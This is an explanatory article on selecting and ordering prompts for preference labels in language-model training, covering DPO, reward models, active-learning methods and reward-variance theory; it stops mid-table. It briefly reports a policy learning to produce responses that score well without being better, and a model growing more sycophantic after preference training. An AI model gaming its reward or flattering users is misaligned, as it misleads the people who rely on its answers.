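# Choosing and ordering the prompts that receive preference labels in language-model training

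## How does a prompt become a preference label?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then adjust it using judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better (preference tuning). A prompt is the input that a model answers, such as a question or an instruction. Each judgement is called a preference label, and it can come from a person or from another model. Developers use these labels because writing a good answer is much harder than comparing two, and defining "good" in code is harder still.

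Human labels are expensive. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with labels delivered over about six weeks. A developer therefore usually has a larger prompt pool (the set of candidate prompts) than it can afford to label, and needs a selection rule, a procedure that ranks or filters the pool. It may also plan the order of the prompts during training. Researchers have proposed many rules for selecting and ordering prompts, but their results conflict, partly because a rule can act at several points in the labelling pipeline and the label can come from several sources.

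### From a prompt to a labelled pair

The prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?" might enter the pool from a log of real conversations, a paid writer or another model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the supervised fine-tuned model generates two responses and a human labeller says which is better. If one response recommends blotting with cold water, the other recommends bleach, which damages wool, and the labeller prefers the first, then the cold-water answer becomes the chosen response and the bleach answer becomes the rejected one.

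Many pipelines sample more than two responses per prompt. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sampled five and, in their main experiments, paired the best-scoring response with the worst. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, used eight, four from the model they were about to train and four from other models. Responses from the current version of the model in training are called on-policy, where the "policy" is that model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Lambert considers on-policy responses the best material for preference labels, but adds that the need for them is not well documented.

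Labellers often record how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of five or eight points, but training usually keeps only which response they preferred. A near-tie and a clear win then look the same in the data. The chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, so it may still be incorrect.

### From labels to rewards

To learn from pairs, developers need a link between comparisons and scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of response 1 beating response 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

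$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the cold-water answer has a reward of 2.0 and the bleach answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the cold-water answer should win about 82% of comparisons. With rewards of 1.2 and 1.1, it would win about 52%, and a single label would be weak evidence of which answer is better.

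A reward model is a language model with an output layer that produces such a score. Developers train it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. On this pair, the loss is 0.20 if the model scores the cold-water answer 1.5 higher than the bleach answer, and 1.70 if it scores the bleach answer 1.5 higher.

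Adding ten to both rewards would not change the results of these formulas. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions imply exactly the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Comparisons within a prompt therefore do not determine whether a score of 3 on one prompt means the same as a score of 3 on another, so a rule that ranks prompts by the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt has a firmer basis than one that ranks them by absolute reward.

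The trained reward model then guides reinforcement learning. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version. For each prompt, the current policy generates several new responses and the reward model scores them. The training code subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The update makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This whole route is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when a model gives the feedback. The prompts in the reinforcement-learning step don't need preference labels, so developers using RLHF choose prompts twice, once for labelling and once for training the policy.

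### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Most experiments on prompt selection for preference labels use it. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal as the reinforcement-learning route, high reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

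$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and what remains is the implicit reward:

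$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
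- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the policy to the reference model. Guo and colleagues use 0.1.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the cold-water answer and halves that of the bleach answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, their implicit rewards become about +0.069 and −0.069, and the loss falls to 0.626. The size of each update depends partly on a weight, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. This weight is one half for every pair at the start, rises where the policy orders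 the two responses wrongly, and shrinks towards zero as the policy separates them correctly. Some pairs therefore change the policy much more than others, and selection rules try to identify the prompts for those pairs in advance.

### Three moments at which to select

A developer can select prompts from their text alone, before any model has answered them. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) did this to build a test set in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They used GPT-4-Turbo to check each of 200,000 user prompts for seven qualities, such as specificity and domain knowledge. They put the cost at roughly $500, or $45 with an open model. A developer could screen prompts the same way before labelling, but this gives no information about how the policy would respond.

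Developers can also select prompts **after sampling and scoring, but before labelling**. The policy answers every prompt in the pool several times, a reward model scores the answers, and the developer sends only some of the prompts to annotators. *Preference variance*, a measure proposed by Guo and colleagues, works this way. One step in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) does too. Its developers look for pairs that their current reward model gets wrong, draw similar pairs from a large unverified set, and then have people and models annotate them. This kind of selection reduces the number of labels needed but requires computation on the whole pool.

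The developer's last chance to filter the data is after labelling. Dropping labelled pairs saves training time and may improve the policy, but the developer has already paid for the labels.

Papers on "selection" often don't distinguish between these moments, or have no annotators at all. In Guo and colleagues' main experiments, one reward model is used both to rank the prompts and to determine which response is preferred. He and colleagues have an open language model score each response from 0 to 9, then use those scores both to choose prompts and to build pairs. Neither set-up saves annotators any work, because a prompt has its labels as soon as the model has scored its responses.

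In one experiment, Guo and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and trained on the tenth of its prompts with the highest preference variance, using the existing labels. Their selection rule does not need those labels, so a developer could have applied it before labeling and bought only a tenth as many. Guo and colleagues call the labels human, but He and colleagues state that GPT-4 made them. The experiment therefore simulates a saving on labels made by a model, and the results may differ for labels made by people.

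### Who gives the labels today

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference labels behind the latest models is unknown, although professional workforces produce data for the most popular ones. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many teams new to the work skip human data and use AI labels or an existing reward model. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the book, Lambert says the move to AI labels began when GPT-4-class models arrived, because earlier models were too unreliable to supervise others.

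For its open model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model on the human-annotated dataset HelpSteer3, votes from users of the Chatbot Arena website, and synthetic safety data, then used it to judge responses during reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a reward model of the same kind compares every possible pair of responses to a prompt, so eight responses would require 28 comparisons. People could not compare responses that quickly during training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also divides the labelling between people and models. It uses a small set of human-verified pairs and a larger set annotated by language models, and its second stage requires no further human supervision.

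Some labels involve no judge. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, builds pairs by taking the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the data: 125,000 pairs with a 32-billion-parameter model's response as chosen and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's as rejected, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. After training on this mixture, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often as before. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to less sycophantic agreement than training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone, so the source of a label can affect what the policy learns even when the loss is the same.

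Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the AI judge's preference probabilities and people's. Collecting more AI labels averages out the noise but does not reduce the bias.

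The later stages of training use both preference labels and tasks that a program can check. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. When there is one, they can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing the learned reward model with a rule-based verifier. Typical tasks are mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that code can test. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), this is the primary reinforcement-learning stage, and RLHF comes later as a separate stage to improve instruction following and interaction quality. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single verifiable-reward stage that covers even chat and safety. Preference labelling remains in use, but it is no longer the main part of reinforcement learning in these recipes.

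### How researchers measure the result

Studies of prompt selection mostly report scores on three benchmarks, and in all three a language model is the judge.

**AlpacaEval 2** tests a model on 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's response with a baseline response, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the tested model's response. Long answers inflate this figure. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts each preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. In the same test, the length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The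 correction also raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

Arena-Hard consists of the 500 prompts that Li and colleagues selected. For each prompt, a judge model compares the tested model's response with one from a strong baseline such as GPT-4, once in each order. The benchmark separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 well-known models with confidence, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench.

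**MT-Bench**, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. Studies usually report an average grade out of ten. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's in over 80% of cases, about as often as people matched each other. But when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. It also accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, or 3 of 20 when it was given a reference solution.

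The choice of test prompts also limits all three. For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues removed non-English and multi-turn conversations and kept mostly technical problems, so a selection rule that favours technical prompts may do well on it because the training data it selects resembles the test. MT-Bench has no safety category. A policy could become worse at refusing dangerous requests, or at answering in Swahili, with little effect on these scores.

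A gain of one or two points from a single training run is also weak evidence that one way of choosing prompts is better than another. If each verdict were a plain win or loss, a win rate of 35% over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and a win rate of 30% over Arena-Hard's 500 prompts would have a standard error of about 2 points. This holds even though two policies tested on the same prompts share part of this error, which can make the difference between them more certain than either score.

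## Why might some prompts be worth more labels than others?

A reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a preference label on one prompt also changes the model's predictions on others. A label is worth little if earlier labels already provided the same information, and a lot if no other prompt in the pool could provide it. Theorists have formalized this idea with the contextual dueling bandit, a mathematical model of learning from comparisons.

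### Labels as measurements

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees a noisy payoff. In the dueling version, it chooses two actions and sees only which one wins. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), Dudík and colleagues first added a context to the dueling version in 2015. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the actions are responses. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) treats both online RLHF and online DPO as contextual dueling bandit problems. In the active version, the learner also chooses the prompt.

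Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, assume that the reward is linear in known features:

$$r(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top \theta^*$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describes the prompt and response, and $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of weights. A developer could take the features from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. If we define $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$, the Bradley-Terry probability that response 1 wins is $\sigma(z^\top\theta^*)$. Each label is therefore a noisy measurement of the weights in one direction, $z$. If a feature has the same value for both responses, it cancels out, and the label carries no information about its weight.

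Suppose the reward has two components, how clear a response is and how safe its medical advice is. Only 1% of the prompts in the pool are medical. The two responses to each medical prompt differ only in safety, and the two responses to every other prompt differ only in clarity. The better response's reward is always 0.5 higher, so labellers prefer it 62% of the time.

A thousand labels on randomly drawn prompts will include about 10 on safety. With ten labels, the majority favours the less safe response about 13% of the time, and the vote is tied another 18% of the time. With 500 labels, a wrong majority is practically impossible. The standard error of a weight after $n$ labels is roughly $1/\sqrt{0.235\,n}$, where 0.235 is the slope of the logistic function at 0.5. This gives the following comparison:

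| Labels on clarity / safety | Standard error, clarity | Standard error, safety | Squared error, averaged over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 / 10 (random draw) | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.0085 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0085 |
| 909 / 91 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.0051 |

An equal split makes the safety estimate seven times as precise, with little loss of precision for clarity. But medical prompts are rare, and averaged over all prompts, the equal split does no better than a random draw. It is better only if the developer cares about the prompts on which the model does worst. The split that minimises the average error gives safety 91 labels, nine times its share of the pool, and cuts that error by 40%. So there is a case for allocating labels deliberately whether the developer cares about the average prompt or the worst ones, but the best split differs between the two.

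### A pool on which random draws fail

Das and colleagues evaluate a policy by its suboptimality gap, the largest amount of true reward it loses on any prompt by not choosing the best response. They construct a pool of $N$ prompts for which labeling randomly drawn prompts leaves a large gap.

Each prompt has two responses, and the first is always better by $\alpha/2$. The feature difference $z$ is $(1, 0)$ for all but one prompt and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ for the odd one, and the true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. If the number of labels $T$ is much smaller than the number of prompts $N$, a random draw will probably miss the odd prompt. The labels on the ordinary prompts all favour the first response, so the best-fitting weights are $(\alpha, 0)$. These weights predict the right winner on every ordinary prompt, but they predict a difference of $-\alpha/2$ on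 the odd one, so the policy picks the worse response there. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the probability of this error is at least 98%.

Das and colleagues describe this as the first provable negative result for RLHF with uniformly drawn prompts, but the result is narrow. The learner that fails still chooses correctly on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts, so the mistake would barely change an average over prompts. The proof also requires a labeling budget much smaller than the pool. It shows that random draws can fail badly for some pools, but not how often real pools are like this.

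### Active Preference Optimization

Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), looks for the comparison whose outcome the current labels say least about. In each round it does the following:

1. It fits the weights $\hat\theta_t$ to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It builds a matrix $H_t = \sum_s \dot\sigma(z_s^\top\hat\theta_t)\, z_s z_s^\top + \lambda I$, which records how much information the labels hold in each direction. The slope $\dot\sigma$ gives more weight to close comparisons, and $\lambda I$ is a small constant term that keeps the matrix invertible.
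3. For every prompt and every pair of its responses, it computes the uncertainty $\sqrt{z^\top H_t^{-1} z}$.
4. It keeps the most uncertain pair for each prompt, then picks the prompt whose pair is the most uncertain of all.
5. It obtains a label for that pair and starts again.

After the last round, APO averages the estimates from all rounds, and the policy chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. In the example with medical prompts, APO would collect about 500 labels on each component. On the pool where random draws fail, the odd prompt would be the more uncertain one after one label on an ordinary prompt, so APO would label it within two rounds.

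Das and colleagues prove that, with high probability, APO's suboptimality gap is at most of the order of $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. Halving this bound takes four times as many labels. The factor $\kappa$ is the inverse of the logistic function's smallest slope over the possible reward differences. It is about 150 if those differences can reach 5, and it grows exponentially with the largest difference. In the pool where random draws fail, the rewards are so large that $\kappa$ is around $N^2$, which makes the bound too loose to be useful at any budget smaller than the pool. The two theorems together do not prove that APO beats random draws on that pool, although its steps suggest that it would.

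The proof assumes Bradley-Terry labels, bounded weights and a fixed, bounded feature map. In an appendix, Das and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward is linear and allow any class of preference functions of limited complexity, provided each prompt has one response that no other response beats on average. The gap still shrinks with $\sqrt{T}$, but the algorithm must search over all functions consistent with the labels so far. Their experiments use the linear version.

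The first experiment used GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews, a pool of 5,000 pairs, and preferences from a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with the reward model from APO's 10% of pairs won 60% of comparisons against a policy trained with the reward model from a random 40%.

The second experiment used Gemma 2B and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, and APO again won 60:40. Das and colleagues sorted about 17,300 pairs by reward gap, as scored by a Mistral-based reward model, then took 4,500 of their 8,000 training pairs from the group with the smallest gaps. This raised the group's share from 43% of the original pairs to 56% of the training set. They chose this mixture because they expected random selection to do worse on it, so the result does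 not show how large the gain would be on the original dataset. The same reward model also scored the final policies.

### Choosing the whole allocation in advance

APO selects labels one at a time. A developer can also work out the best allocation before buying any labels by using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about which measurements to take when each one is costly.

The labels leave a region of plausible weights, shaped like an ellipse when there are two weights and like an ellipsoid when there are more. Every label shrinks the region in the direction $z$ that it measures. A D-optimal design makes the volume of this region as small as possible. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any reward difference in the pool. For linear regression, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same allocation achieves both. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues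 (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend this result to prompts with several responses. For pairs, their design gives prompt $i$ a share $\pi(i)$ of the labels and chooses the shares to maximise

$$\log\det \sum_i \pi(i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

If a share $p$ of the labels goes to medical prompts in the example above, the determinant is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. The design therefore gives 500 labels to each component, whatever the proportion of medical prompts in the pool.

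Mukherjee and colleagues give a similar example, in which only one of $L$ questions reveals a particular feature. Their method bounds the worst squared error at roughly $d^2/n$ after $n$ queries, compared with $dL/n$ for random draws, where $d$ is the number of features. With 3 features and 100 questions, the second bound is about 33 times the first. They also show that some optimal design uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ questions. With 36 features, that is 666 questions, however many there are in the pool. The rest would get no labels, and the model would have to predict preferences on them from the features alone.

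This calculation treats every comparison as equally informative, but under the Bradley-Terry model a close comparison gives more information about the weights than a lopsided one. The exact amount depends on the weights the developer is trying to learn. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by using a lower bound on the information. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that designs based on such linear approximations may not be optimal. Its method estimates the full information matrix instead and selects both the labeller and the conversation.

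To test their design, Mukherjee and colleagues took 2,000 questions from the Anthropic dataset, each with two responses, and measured how many pairs the learned weights put in the wrong order. Their design needed 300 queries to match what APO and random draws achieved with 1,000. On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, it needed 150 queries to match APO's result after 500. But they simulated the feedback from a linear reward fitted to the real preferences, so the method's assumption that the reward is linear was guaranteed to hold. They also note that random draws are competitive when the features cover the space evenly.

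### Do near-ties deserve more labels?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these designs have the wrong goal. Suppose that the estimated reward difference is 2.0 ± 1.0 for one pair of responses and 0.1 ± 0.3 for another. A method based only on the width of the interval would label the first pair, even though its whole interval lies above zero and the better response is already clear. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair, because its interval includes zero and either response could be better.

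In their setting, each prompt comes with one fixed pair of responses, and the learner must predict the winner of every pair. Their greedy rule labels the pair with the largest value of

$$D_t(z) - |\hat\theta_t^\top z|$$

where $D_t(z)$ is half the width of the confidence interval and the second term is the estimated distance from a tie. The scores of the two pairs above are −1.0 and 0.2. Zhao and Jun calculate the saving for a pool in which each of $d$ pairs depends on its own weight, and all but one have a reward difference of 1. If the last pair has a difference of $\epsilon$, a rule based on width needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels and the greedy rule about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

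Zhao and Jun also propose a slower algorithm with a general guarantee. It divides each pair's uncertainty by the pair's distance from a tie and allocates labels to reduce the largest ratio. The number of labels it needs depends on how many pairs are close to a tie, whereas earlier guarantees covered the worst possible problem of a given size. They prove that the leading term in this number is near the minimum for any equally reliable method, as long as true reward differences are not too large. A practical drawback is that the algorithm must label all the pairs selected in its main rounds a second time at the end to obtain the guarantee.

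Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on the Anthropic dataset, training a linear reward model on features from a frozen Gemma 2 model and adding labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, reward models trained with the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained with random draws, APO, D-optimal design and two other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs closest to a tie, started slowly and nearly caught up. When the reward models had to pick the best of eight responses to new prompts, the greedy rule did best on average, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

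Choosing only near-ties can give poor results. Zhao and Jun tested their slower algorithm on an artificial pool of 100 pairs in which labels on the 40 closest would all have given nearly the same information. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on those pairs and did much worse than every other method, because it learned too little about the rest.

The value of labelling near-ties also depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ordered pair as one mistake, however small the difference. By their scaling, a pair with a reward difference of 0.01 needs on the order of 10,000 labels, and a policy that gets it wrong loses only 0.01 in reward. They argue that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, and that the suboptimality gap doesn't count mistakes below first place. This is a good reason to label near-ties when the reward model is the product, but a weaker one when only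 the policy's best response matters. Selecting prompts by Guo and colleagues' preference variance instead favours those whose responses differ widely in reward.

### From linear rewards to language models

All of these results depend on the features. If the features do not distinguish safe medical advice from unsafe advice, a method like APO will measure no uncertainty about safety and give medical prompts no priority. Random sampling would still provide about ten labels on them. *ActiveDPO* (2025) makes the related criticism that methods with guarantees either assume a linear reward or do not use the language model itself to select data. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) replaces the linear model with a neural network.

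Features also change when a developer trains the whole model, as is normal in DPO. A comparison that looked redundant under the old features may be informative under the new ones, so the developer would have to recompute the uncertainties during training. Zhao and Jun froze the language model partly to avoid this problem. They left open how a better reward model affects the final policy.

Even when selection works, better prompts may not be the reason. APO chooses the prompt and the two responses together, and in its experiments it selects from ready-made pairs, so a gain over random draws could come from better prompts, more informative pairs or both. Das and colleagues themselves stress the choice of responses, arguing that if the second response is random, the first will almost always win and the label will provide little information.

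An earlier paper, *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to separating the two. Its method estimates the probability that each response would beat a randomly chosen one. It picks the prompt on which the best achievable value of this probability is most uncertain, then compares the most promising response with a random one. The method's worst-case bound also shrinks with $\sqrt{T}$, and it allows some non-linear rewards. But the bound requires the reward and the winning probability to be smooth in the same sense, which Das and colleagues say does not hold in general under the Bradley-Terry model.

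Mehta and colleagues ran a simulation with ten artificial reward functions, comparing their method with a version that chose responses in the same way but drew prompts at random. After 500 comparisons, choosing the prompts had reduced both the median and the largest loss across prompts. Any gain came from the choice of prompts alone, but the simulation was simple, with each prompt and each response represented by a single number. Their language-model experiments compare the method with random sampling in DPO, which changes both the prompts and the responses, so they don't isolate the effect of choosing prompts.

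## Should labels go to prompts whose answers earn widely different rewards?

The methods above choose comparisons for what they reveal about people's preferences. Other researchers look for the prompts that will change the policy most. If all the policy's responses to a prompt earn nearly the same reward, reinforcement learning on that prompt changes the policy very little, so prompts whose rewards vary widely look like a better use of labels.

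### Why equal rewards stop the policy from learning

Suppose the policy answers the wool-rug prompt four times, recommends bleach every time, and gets a reward of −1 for each answer. The answers are bad, but the rewards don't favour any of them over the others. For a prompt $x$, the gradient (the direction in which training moves the policy's parameters) is

$$\nabla_\theta V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-V(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

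where $V(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's responses. Each response counts in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below this average. If every reward is −1, the average is also −1, every term is zero, and the policy stays as it is.

Nearly equal rewards cause the same trouble, as Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved. For rewards between −1 and 1, they showed that

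$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6L\gamma\; \mathrm{SD}(x)^{2/3}$$

Here $\mathrm{SD}(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's responses, $L$ is the maximum response length, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's next-token scores. Dividing the standard deviation by eight divides the bound by four. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a prompt can have a tiny gradient even when the policy answers it badly. The result also holds for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, at the start of each iteration.

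Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from GPT-2 and T5-base on the seven text-generation datasets of the GRUE benchmark. Three datasets contained many prompts whose responses had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. On one of them, NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial standard deviation of reward and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning on reference answers. The policy could therefore learn from low-spread prompts when it had reference answers to imitate.

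Learning on these prompts is slow not only because good responses can be too rare for the policy to sample. Razin and colleagues showed this using classification tasks with few possible outputs, where they could compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on low-spread inputs, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward. The Adam optimizer they used did not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, to which the low-spread inputs contributed almost nothing.

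On NarrativeQA, a higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs did not help. A round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. With 1% of the examples and 40% of the fine-tuning steps, the policy reached 96% of the reward it got with the full round. For a prompt with low reward spread, a demonstration may therefore be more useful than a preference label. These experiments used small models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

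### Accurate reward models can teach slowly

The same problem can arise even when a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. If it scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50, the policy learns little from the difference. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

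The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and prompts from UltraFeedback. A strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement and provided the "true" reward. The researchers trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences. They built a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing their order, which made it perfectly accurate but left it with a reward variance of 0.11. The five trained models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Training the policy with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training it with less accurate ones.

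After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to have low variance.

High variance was not enough either. In a separate test of public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and it raised the true reward no more than the other models did. Even with the trained reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner in long runs and sometimes fell, because the policy had learned to produce responses that scored well without being better.

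Multiplying every reward by two multiplies the variance by four, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that rescaling did not change the trends, and they warn that it also amplifies noise in the gradient estimates. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes a more elaborate adjustment, which raises the variance within a group of responses while keeping their average reward and ranking the same. Since the ranking doesn't change, a higher variance doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt offers more information about which response is better.

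These results concern the choice of a reward model for a given set of prompts, and applying them to the choice of prompts takes a further step. A prompt's reward spread also depends on the policy and the reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can give a high reward variance for one policy and a low variance for another. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also finds that the success of RLHF depends on whether the policy and the reward model belong to the same model family. A ranking of prompts by reward spread may therefore not hold for another policy, or for the same policy later in training.

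The training algorithm also matters. *SPROUT* (2026), a paper on tuning image generators, points out that standardising the rewards within each group of responses removes their raw scale. Rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0 then have the same effect as rewards of 1.01, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.00, and only a group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing. According to *SPROUT*, some existing methods discard only these zero-variance prompts, while others favour the prompts with the highest variance.

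The theory supports discarding low-variance prompts much more than it supports favouring high-variance ones. Razin and colleagues prove upper bounds on the gradient or lower bounds on training time, which show that low-variance prompts are slow to learn from, but not that high-variance prompts are useful. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) also prove upper bounds, which are largest when half the responses are correct. *MMR1* (2025) goes further and proves, for a basic algorithm called REINFORCE, that the expected improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance. But this improvement is in the reward that the algorithm maximises, which can rise without the true reward rising, as with RM-Gemma-2B.

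### Preference variance

Because DPO learns from comparisons, Guo and colleagues measure the spread of predicted preferences. Preference variance (PVar) is the variance of the probability that one response beats another, when both come from the policy:

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y_i,\,y_j \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,p(x; y_i, y_j)\,\big]$$

To estimate it, they sample $n$ responses, score them with a reward model, and turn the difference between each pair of scores into a probability $\hat p$ with the logistic function:

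$$\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\hat p(x;y_i,y_j) - \tfrac12\Big)^2$$

The average probability is always one half, because if response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.9, response 2 beats response 1 with probability 0.1. PVar runs from 0, when every pair is a tie, to 0.25, when every pair has a certain winner.

The table compares PVar with two simpler measures on four prompts with four responses each.

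| Rewards | Reward gap | Reward variance | PVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.097 |
| 2, 2, 2, −4 | 6 | 6.75 | 0.124 |
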